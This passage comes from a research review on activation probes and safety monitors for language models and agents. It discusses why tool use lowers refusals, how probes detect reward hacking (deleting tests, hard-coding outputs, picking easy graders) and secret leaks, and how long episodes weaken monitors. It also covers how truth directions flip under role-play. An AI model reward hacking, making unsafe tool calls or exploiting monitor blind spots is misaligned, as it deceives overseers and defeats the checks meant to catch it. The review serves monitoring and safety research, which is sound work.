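Shifting every score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the JSON layout must affect harmful and harmless requests differently or spread their scores out. For each class, Pan and colleagues measured the average change in activation from the plain-text version of an input to its JSON version, which they call the Schema Direction. On Llama, the change for harmful requests pointed away from the chat-trained direction at every layer, so the layout lowered their scores. For harmless requests, the change pointed the same way as the chat-trained direction in the later layers, so the layout raised their scores there.

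They then subtracted the harmful-request Schema Direction from Llama's activations while it answered harmful requests with tools. At a strength of 4, refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5% and harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%, while 7.5% of the outputs were invalid. At 8, 20.0% of the outputs were refusals and 77.5% were invalid, and at 12 every output was invalid.

The result at strength 4 is evidence that the change in activations contributes to the unsafe calls. The evidence would be stronger if Pan and colleagues had also tested steering with random directions and steering on harmless requests, because an intervention that made the model refuse everything could produce the same figures.

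### Five versions of each request

An agent input usually both lists tools and asks the model to use them. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues separated the two in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). They point out that an earlier paired comparison, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), had no condition in which the model could see the tools but had to answer in prose.

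They gave eight open models AgentHarm requests in five versions, each with three wordings of the final instruction. The table shows refusal rates on the harmful requests. "Urged" means the system prompt also told the model to use tools where it could.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools listed, prose requested | Tools listed, prose requested, urged | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
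| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

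Describing the model as an agent had little effect without tools. Listing the tools lowered refusal on every model, even though the prompt asked for plain English. Listing them without the urging accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the tool specifications cause most of the decline.

However, the measurement changes with the setting. Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to detect refusals in the two versions without tools but counted calls to the harmful function in the three with tools, so a harmful answer in prose would not count as compliance there. The refusal rates in chat could also be inflated, because a model without tools may decline only because it cannot act. Models declined 30% to 82% of the harmless requests in chat, often for that reason. On harmful requests, they cited only the missing tools in at most about 5%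 of replies, though the Llama models gave no reason in most of their refusals.

### How a small cosine can go with good transfer

Rodríguez and colleagues fitted one direction to the chat inputs and another to the inputs that requested a tool call. Like Pan and colleagues, they took the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the last input token. They call each one a harm direction.

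| Model | Cosine of the two directions | Chat direction on chat | Chat direction on tool inputs | Tool direction on tool inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.26 | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.887 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.820 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.25 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.890 |
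| Gemma-4-31B | 0.22 | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.735 |

On tool inputs, the chat direction's average AUROC was 0.855 and the tool direction's was 0.863. The chat direction did better on four models, which is possible because a difference of means is not always the best linear probe. Despite their similar average AUROCs, the two directions had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.71. Noise cannot explain cosines this low, since directions fitted to separate halves of the requests within the same setting had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99.

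On Gemma-4-31B, the cosine was 0.22. If this were the similarity that determines transfer, the formula linking similarity to AUROC would predict about 0.61 on tool inputs, far below the observed 0.879. As with directions for truth, the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer. The chat direction can be written as

r_chat = 0.22·r_tool + 0.98·q

where q is a unit vector at right angles to the tool direction. Suppose that activations on tool inputs hardly vary along q. The second term then adds nearly the same number to every score, and the chat direction ranks the inputs almost exactly as the tool direction does. On chat inputs, activations may vary along q and help to separate the classes.

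Combining the two directions' scores changed the AUROC on tool inputs by at most 0.02 compared with the better direction alone. Each direction therefore adds little to what the other captures, which also fits this explanation. The constant that q contributes could still make an alarm threshold set on chats unreliable on tool inputs.

### Different neurons, and a higher bar for refusal

The model may still compute the harm signal differently in the two settings. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each neuron in four late layers contributed to the difference between harmful and harmless requests, along a harm direction fitted to both settings together. Within one setting, the neurons' contributions ranked in nearly the same order on separate halves of the requests (rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98,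 except for 0.72 on gpt-oss-20b). Between chat and tool inputs, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.45.

To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers selected the neurons that contributed more in chat and those that contributed more with tools, then fixed each set at its average activity on harmless requests. In all seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, when sets had 800 or more neurons, fixing a setting's own neurons reduced its harm score more than fixing the other setting's neurons or a matched random set. Some of this is expected because each set was chosen for contributing more in its own setting, but the researchers measured the effect on requests they had not used to select the neurons. The same test on attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, gave inconsistent results. The experiment shows that the harm signal has partly different sources in the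 two settings. It does not show that these sources control what the model does, because it did not measure refusals.

Rodríguez and colleagues studied the decision to refuse itself by comparing requests with equal harm scores. In chat, models refused harmful requests at almost any score. With tools, they mostly complied at low scores and refused only at higher ones. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

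Tools also shift the activations, so the same score may not reflect the same harm in both settings. On every model except gpt-oss-20b, tools lowered the harm score of at least 81% of requests. This shift cannot explain the higher threshold. If tools lower a request's score, the request would have scored even higher in chat, yet the model complies with it more often than with a chat request that has the same score. The shift was not specific to harm, since it ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles of shifts along 400 random directions.

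### Two names for the same contrast

The two studies define "refusal direction" differently, so their findings may conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues write that tool specifications weaken the model's "internal refusal signals", while Rodríguez and colleagues write that harm remains readable and that refusal changes downstream of it. But Pan and colleagues' refusal direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which Rodríguez and colleagues call a harm direction. Rodríguez and colleagues reserve "refusal direction" for the difference between harmful requests that the model refuses and those it complies with.

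The measurements are close on the one model whose full set of scores both studies report, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Study | Chat direction on chat | Chat direction on tool inputs | Tool direction on tool inputs | Share of target-trained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 0.927 | 0.740 | 0.834 | 72% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 | 79% |

Both studies find partial transfer, but Pan and colleagues emphasize what is lost, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasize what remains. Pan and colleagues' headline figures come from Llama-3.1-8B, which has the lowest share of target-trained gain among the eight models in Rodríguez and colleagues' study.

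A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose that one component separates harmful from harmless requests in both settings, and a second, at right angles to it, does so only in chat. Let D_chat and D_tool be the distances between the class means in the two settings, in standard deviations. The chat direction is a mixture of both components, so on tool inputs it separates the classes by only

D_tool² / D_chat

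Pan and colleagues' scores of 0.927 and 0.834 correspond to distances of 2.06 and 1.37. From these distances, the model predicts a transfer score of 0.741, and they measured 0.740. For Rodríguez and colleagues' figures on Llama-3.1-8B, it predicts 0.828, compared with a measured 0.809. It cannot describe the four language models on which the chat direction did better than the tool direction, because it assumes the tool direction is the best available.

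The chat-only component might be the model's preparation to refuse. Harm and refusal usually go together in chat data, so a direction fitted to that data will mix them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent the two separately. Steering along a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether models judged the instructions harmful. But the calculation above would give the same result for any component that separates the classes only in chat.

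Gupta and colleagues provide further evidence that the harmful-harmless contrast does not simply turn refusal on or off. When they removed their chat-trained version of it from the activations, refusal fell in three models but rose in the other two, from 78% to 94% on Qwen3-14B and from 66% to 100% on Gemma-3-27B.

### Recognizing harm and acting on it

In Rodríguez and colleagues' results on Qwen3-32B, recognition declined much less than refusal when tools were added. The chat direction scored 0.944 on chats and 0.913 on tool inputs, while the refusal rate fell from 96.8% to 29.5%. Across the eight models, better transfer was, if anything, associated with a larger drop in refusal (rank correlation 0.45), but eight models are too few to establish a trend.

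A second dataset, by Rodríguez and colleagues, gives a more extreme case. It contains 250 requests to send someone's private information to an unauthorized person, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Qwen3-8B refused 86.4% of the privacy-sensitive requests in chat and none when asked to use a tool, yet a direction fitted to the tool inputs perfectly separated the privacy-sensitive requests from the harmless ones. The wording may have made this easy, because each harmless request said that the message should contain no private information.

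Tools may still weaken the harm signal just enough to change the model's decision. Gupta and colleagues tested this by setting each tool input's score along the chat-trained direction to that of the matching chat input. This stopped 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls on four models and 90% on Gemma-3-27B, mostly because the models then made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The 13% was on Llama-3.1-70B, where tools had not lowered the score. A weaker harm signal therefore seems to explain a minority of the unsafe calls on most models. Pan and colleagues' steering had a larger effect, but it reversed the whole average change caused by the JSON, not only the part along the harm direction.

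Refusing in words and declining to call a tool are also partly separate. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven open models a web address and asked them to use the page for a harmful task. In 33.6% of the cases where the models fetched the page, they also wrote a refusal. Training models to refuse in plain text reduced harmful calls in those that still used tools for harmless requests, so the two decisions are connected, but some harmful calls remained.

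Even without tools, a model's refusals can weaken while probes still detect which requests are harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models further on harmless data such as general instructions and math problems, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Probes fitted to the original models still separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Their AUROC was at least 0.9987 at the last token of the request.

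The probes did worse a few tokens later. A chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking, adds several tokens after the request to start the assistant's turn. At the last of these tokens, the probes' separation between the classes fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusal had weakened. With the original threshold, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

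The three studies by Pan, Rodríguez and Gupta and their colleagues all used activations from just before the answer. Cao and colleagues, who tested the effect of further training, found a greater loss there than at the end of the request. A probe applied at the end of the request might therefore transfer to tool inputs better than the figures above suggest. However, none of the three studies compares the two positions, and tools may affect the model differently from further training.

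For monitoring, a transferable harm probe is useful mainly as a filter on requests. It can flag a harmful request whether the model refuses or complies, so its flags don't distinguish harmful compliance from refusal. In all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, lower scores along the chat-trained direction predicted unsafe tool calls, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86. An alarm that fires only at high scores would therefore tend to catch requests the model was going to refuse anyway and miss more of those it carries out.

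Some unsafe calls also involve no harmful request, as when a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared directions for harmful content and for unsafe tool use in agent transcripts. For unsafe tool use, they used pairs of transcripts that differed only in the specification of the called tool. A direction fitted to these pairs ranked up to 98% of held-out pairs correctly, but in most layers it was nearly orthogonal to the direction for harmful content. Estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data had cosine similarities of up to 0.81 on one model and 0.87 on another, so noise does not explain the difference between the two directions. Inside the three safety classifiers they tested, each direction was less accurate on the other kind of harm. A probe trained only on harmful chats has no examples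 from which to learn the direction for unsafe tool use.

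## Reward-hacking probes and alarms over long episodes

Reward hacking, or earning a high score on a task by defeating its purpose, is another kind of misconduct that needs no harmful request. A coding agent told to fix a bug can delete the test that exposes it. In a chat, a model can fill an essay with the keywords that a grader counts. These examples share almost no wording, so a probe that detected both would be good evidence for a shared feature. Agents also work in long episodes, which give a probe many more chances to raise a false alarm.

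### A reward-hacking score for text

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. For each model, they trained two adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change the model's behavior. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit a grading rule.

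The probe records the activation at every token in the last four layers. In each layer, a sparse autoencoder turns the activation into 8,000 features. The researchers standardize these features, reduce them to their principal components and fit a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·PCA(Std(SAE(h))) + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the token comes from the hack adapter. The monitor averages p over the reasoning tokens, or the answer tokens if there is no reasoning, and then over the four layers. It flags a text if the result is at least 0.5. The last step is a linear probe, but the autoencoder makes the whole pipeline nonlinear.

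They also tested the monitor on unseen adapters trained with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking data. Its average score rose with the share of reward-hacking data. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.760 and 0.946 on these mixtures and between 0.784 and 0.961 on the hack adapters. F1 is hard to interpret when hacking is common, because a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.87 if 77% of the answers were hacks.

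The training labels are a bigger problem because they indicate which adapter generated a text, not whether the text shows reward hacking. The probe might detect traces of the fine-tuning even in honest answers, and these traces would also grow with the share of reward-hacking data.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, avoided this by labeling what a single model did. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, and a judge model decided which ones tampered with tests or hard-coded the expected outputs. Their best activation-only probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 when it ranked attempts at the same problem. The prompts invited shortcuts, which were rare otherwise, but the detectors still scored 0.96 to 1.00 on data without the invitation. Activations therefore carry information about reward hacking in code, not only about which model wrote the code.

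### The same score in agents

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied the text-trained score to agents that reason briefly before each action. Their main environment, Gameable ALFWorld, is a text game about household tasks with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. The second environment, WebShop, is a simulated store where the risk is a bad purchase.

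At each step, they tried to predict the next action from five summaries of the score during the reasoning, such as its mean and its trend near the end. They combined these summaries with a new logistic regression fitted on agent data, so only the token-level score transferred without retraining. Other versions added entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and context, such as the step number, the previous action and whether a way to cheat was available. The table gives the results for Qwen in Gameable ALFWorld.

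| Next action | Inputs | AUROC | Precision-recall area above chance | Recall when flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action | Reward-hack score | 0.565 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Any bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Any bad action | Score, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Explicit exploit | Reward-hack score | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Explicit exploit | Score and entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
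| Explicit exploit | Score, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score must be combined with entropy and context to predict risk. This holds for bad actions in general, but that category includes invalid moves and steps backward, which a reward-hacking probe would not be expected to detect. For explicit exploits, the score alone had the highest AUROC and recall, and adding entropy improved only the area under the precision-recall curve.

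The 0.769 is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because it pools steps from five adapters. The adapter trained on half reward-hacking data produced about 137 of the 184 exploits. (The study gives this adapter's exploit rate as 45% of steps, but the total of 184 fits only if each exploit was counted under two labels, which makes the rate 22.5%.) Ranking steps only by their adapter's exploit rate would give an AUROC of about 0.90. Within the adapter trained on half reward-hacking data, the score alone reached 0.834 at one reasoning length, but that is the best of several saved results and rests on 39 exploits.

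A higher average score did not mean more frequent cheating. The hack adapter had the highest average, 0.966, but used an exploit on only about 1% of steps. The adapter with 10% reward-hacking data averaged 0.283, below the control adapter's 0.495, but used an exploit on about 2.5% of steps. The control agents' average was just under the 0.5 threshold from the text study, so that threshold would probably flag many honest steps.

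In WebShop, the score and entropy together predicted bad purchases with an AUROC of 0.596 on Qwen (30 cases) and 0.649 on Llama (12 cases).

### A score that depends on context

An agent may be inclined to cheat but have no way to do it. Suppose it is inclined to cheat at half of its steps, independently has a way to cheat at one step in ten, and cheats whenever both are true. A probe that detected the inclination perfectly would predict cheating with an AUROC of only 0.76, because the agent is also inclined to cheat at 47% of the steps where it doesn't cheat. Among the steps where cheating is possible, the probe's AUROC would be 1.

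A feature can transfer intact from text to agents even if its score predicts actions poorly. To test whether a feature has transferred, researchers should compare steps at which the agent had the same options. A less direct test is to add context to the predictor. Because context can predict actions by itself, this test should measure how much the score improves a predictor that already has the context.

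Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, made a comparison of this kind for a different behavior, leaking secrets. In each episode, one agent presses another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret that the second agent's operator has told it to keep. Raghav trained a probe on these episodes to predict whether the model's next output will contain the secret, before the model writes any of it. Raghav compared the probe's score for each output only with its scores for others from the same scenario and round, so the probe could not do well by recognizing either. The AUROC on Qwen3-32B was 0.98.

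However, a classifier that only counted words in the latest message reached 0.96, so the activations added little. In new episodes, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of the disclosures made right after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rules allowed them. Matching the context showed that the probe could predict disclosures, but did not show that it could distinguish forbidden disclosures from allowed ones.

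### Length as a shift of its own

Even if the feature and its meaning stay the same, a longer transcript changes the distribution of the pooled score. Suppose that a monitor takes the maximum over all tokens, and that each honest token has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Neighboring tokens usually have similar scores, so false alarms cluster and the true figure would be lower. But a false alarm still becomes more likely as the transcript gets longer, and an agent's transcript can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

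Taking the mean, by contrast, dilutes a brief signal, as in the earlier example of a lie that raised the score by 3 on 20 tokens. The table compares the two pooling rules for a hack with the same effect, assuming honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the last two columns, the threshold is reset at each length so that 1% of honest transcripts trigger the alarm.

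| Tokens | False alarms of the maximum, old threshold | Recall of the maximum, reset threshold | Recall of the mean, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 98% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 89% | 33% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 56% | 4% |

Resetting the threshold fixes the false alarms, but recall still falls as episodes get longer, much faster for the mean than for the maximum. A compromise is to average over a short moving window and take the highest average. With a window of 20 tokens, this would catch nearly every hack in the example even at 10,000 tokens, because averaging over so few tokens reduces the noise without diluting the signal.

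It is less clear whether real hacks produce such short signals. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tracked the score along a reward-hacking direction through coding episodes of up to 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens. They noticed that the score fluctuated sharply before the model mentioned or carried out a hack, and suggest that peaks may predict hacks better than averages. But Wilhelm and Kao found no general rise before risky actions. In Wilhelm and colleagues' text study, the score started high and declined on Llama but rose toward the end on Qwen, so the best way to pool scores may depend on the model.

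### Gemini probes on long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested pooling on a much larger scale in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than the model's own behavior, but the effect of length should be similar.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds using only short prompts. They tested the probes on long prompts, made by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

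| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, multi-turn | False alarms, long | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Attention within a moving window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
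| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The first two rows matter most for transfer. Both probes learn their weights by training with a mean, but the second scores a prompt by the highest value of a running average in which the newest token always has half the weight. This change alone reduced missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the direction must still have responded to the attacks. However, the second probe also gave false alarms on three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations, which were about cybersecurity and designed to resemble attacks. There seem to have been only 61 of these conversations, since every percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/61, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

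Two new designs avoided most of this trade-off on long prompts. MultiMax learns several scoring directions, takes the highest token score for each and adds these scores. The other design, which the researchers selected, computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Both apply a small neural network to the activations first, so neither is a linear probe. The selected design nearly matched a probe trained on long prompts, which had cost 22 times as much to train. It still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included some.

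No pooling rule was best in every evaluation. Jiang and colleagues trained several types of probe on attempts in which the model cheated mostly by editing tests, then evaluated them on problems where it could not edit the tests and cheated in its solution instead. MultiMax had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.785 for the mean and 0.671 for attention. But when they applied probes trained on both kinds of cheating to another coding environment without changing them, attention scored 0.917 and MultiMax only 0.634. Trying only one of these two rules would have led to the wrong conclusion about transfer in one of the evaluations. A badly placed threshold cannot explain the low scores because AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold.

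### Alarms per task

Operators need to know the false-alarm rate per task, because a single alarm can halt an agent or call in a human reviewer. Gao, whose October 2026 study also supplied the earlier figures on threshold drift, shows how quickly small error rates add up. If a task contains n independent chances for a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 5% per attempt becomes 40% over ten attempts.

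Gao tested monitors in four settings, fixing each threshold before looking at the test data. The thresholds were based on the highest score among the safe attempts at each calibration task. On AgentDojo, with 100 calibration tasks and ten attempts at each, the threshold was the second-highest of these scores for a 5% false-alarm rate and the fifth-highest for 10%. These choices leave a margin so that, if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the true rate stays within the limit with 95% confidence.

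| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Activations and text | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, before the model answers | Activations and text | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, planted instructions | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, failed browser tasks | Activations, last token | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

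The settings failed for different reasons. In the first two, the false-alarm rates were within their limits, but the scores of positive and negative cases overlapped too much for high recall. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 safe calibration tasks, too few to certify either limit, so the monitor stayed off. On AgentDojo, the 10% threshold drifted, as described earlier. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, a drift this large would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

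The probe in Raghav's study had the same difficulty with longer episodes. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary outputs, it caught 82% of the leaks. But leak-free episodes had a median of 23 scored outputs, and 59% of these episodes contained at least one false alarm. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 69%, so the false alarms clustered somewhat. A stricter threshold, chosen to flag only about 5% of leak-free episodes, caught just 26% of the episodes with a leak.

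Monitors that read only text have this problem too. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts failures from the written record of an agent's actions. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it raised no alert in 25 of 48 experimental runs.

### Whether poor alarms count against a shared feature

A probe's poor performance as an alarm is, by itself, weak evidence against a feature common to chats and agents. Gao and Raghav trained their agent probes on agent data, so failed transfer from chats cannot explain the low recall in those tests. A chat-trained probe that performs equally poorly as an alarm might have transferred from chats without getting worse.

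Low recall can have causes other than poor calibration or failed transfer. If setting a new threshold on honest agent transcripts of similar length restores recall, then calibration was the problem. If recall stays low, the pooling rule may be diluting the signal, or the signal may be too weak for any probe. To separate these cases from a failure of transfer, the chat-trained probe can be compared with the target-trained ceiling, which is the performance of a probe trained on agent transcripts with the same pooling and context. If the chat-trained probe reaches that ceiling, the low recall is not evidence about whether the feature is shared. If it falls far short, its direction is missing something that matters in agents. This is evidence against a single shared feature, but the feature could still be partly shared.

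The strongest evidence that text and agentic settings share a reward-hacking feature is behavioral and shows transfer from agents to text. Meek and colleagues found that steering with directions taken from coding episodes also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks. Wilhelm and Kao's result from text to agents is harder to judge because they did not compare the text-trained score with one trained on the agents' own exploits. Without that comparison, their result of 0.769 could be most of what the activations can predict one step ahead, or only a small part of it.

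## Whether a direction keeps its meaning across turns and personas

A probe can keep separating two classes in a new setting even though what it tracks has changed. Suppose a direction fitted to chats separates statements the assistant would affirm from those it would deny. In a later conversation the model plays a fortune teller, and the same direction now separates statements the fortune teller would affirm from those she would deny. A test on ordinary facts would show perfect transfer, because both characters agree that Paris is in France. To detect the change, the test would have to include statements on which they disagree.

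This possibility complicates all three readings of a successful transfer. If there is one underlying feature, it might represent what the current character accepts as true, so a probe could find it everywhere and still miss a falsehood that the character accepts. If the probe relies on surface correlates, the cues that set up a character are further correlates, and they can change halfway through a transcript. If features are partly shared, the amount of sharing may vary from turn to turn, and a shared direction may reverse. A transfer matrix has one number for each pair of datasets, so it averages over these changes.

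### Facts that flip during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity, added "Yes" and "No" to each as possible answers, and took the activation at the answer token. A logistic regression on these activations predicted whether the answer was correct, which gave them a factuality direction. They found an ethics direction in the same way from questions about ethics. To see how well a direction worked at some point in a conversation, they appended new questions there and computed

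margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the right answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the wrong one. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher on the whole.

In the first test, the user declared that it was opposite day, and two absurd answers followed, one of which placed all Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After these few turns, both margins were negative. The probes may have been tracking the answer the context called for, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality direction on questions asked both normally and on opposite day. Von Klinski and colleagues used much the same remedy with their forced-opposite questions.

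The refitted direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At the start of the consciousness conversation, the probe scored "No" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), but by the end it scored "Yes" higher. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma.

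The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct in each context.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

These figures may explain why the margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same in the longer conversations. A character who believes in chakras has no reason to deny that sound needs a medium, whereas opposite day applies to every question. The margin mostly reversed where the answers did. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in these same conversations, which makes those questions more likely to appear stable. But the different kinds of question kept the same order at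 every layer where factuality was readable, so the choice of layer does not explain the contrast.

Other tests suggest that the model had taken on a role rather than lost the knowledge. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin rose and fell depending on which copy was speaking. It changed much less after a science-fiction story that the user had requested. Adding a turn in which the model criticized its own chakra answers partly restored the margin. Unexpectedly, this turn also lowered the margin for generic questions, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The direction therefore does not simply track the answer the model is about to give.

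The effect of steering can also change during a conversation. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the model would say "Yes". Adding this direction made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but less likely after the chakras conversation. A developer who had checked the intervention only in the consciousness conversation would have missed the reversal. However, these results provide little evidence about the causal role of the factuality direction, which the researchers fitted at a different token.

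The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, all far from ordinary use. Questions about consciousness are also an awkward test, because the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" may depend on the speaker. The chakra questions have clearer answers, so they are stronger evidence.

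### Role-play that barely moves the truth score

Other evidence suggests that a convincing character can leave a truth direction almost unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B the personas of ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They scored false statements that the persona would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that an invisible ether carries light waves. On their scale, the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1.

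Training the model on in-character answers raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. The trained model almost always spoke as the character, but when challenged, it defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time. The effects were larger for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. That training raised the scores of statements denying or praising historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

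Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. More thorough character training rotated it further, to an average cosine of 0.40, but raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.12. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's judgments have changed.

It is unclear why Gemma's factuality direction reversed in conversation while Llama's truth direction hardly responded to personas. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn rather than as the model's own answers, but their results changed little when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn. The framing may matter more, because a prompt that tells the model to play Darwin makes the pretense explicit, as the science-fiction stories did, while nothing in the chakras conversation marks it as fiction.

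*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It distinguishes shallow roles, such as Darwin, from a few stable personas that a model tends to settle into and resists leaving. The candidates are the default assistant, the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment, and possibly one that claims to be conscious. On this view, only a change of persona should change what the model represents as true. In the scripted argument, however, the factuality margin reversed with each change of speaker, which fits this view poorly because a stable persona should not change so easily.

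### A direction for what the current character prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents how much a model favors a task. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and recorded which one the model completed. They then fitted a utility μ, with an uncertainty σ, to each task. In a model of this kind, the chance of choosing task i over task j is

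P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

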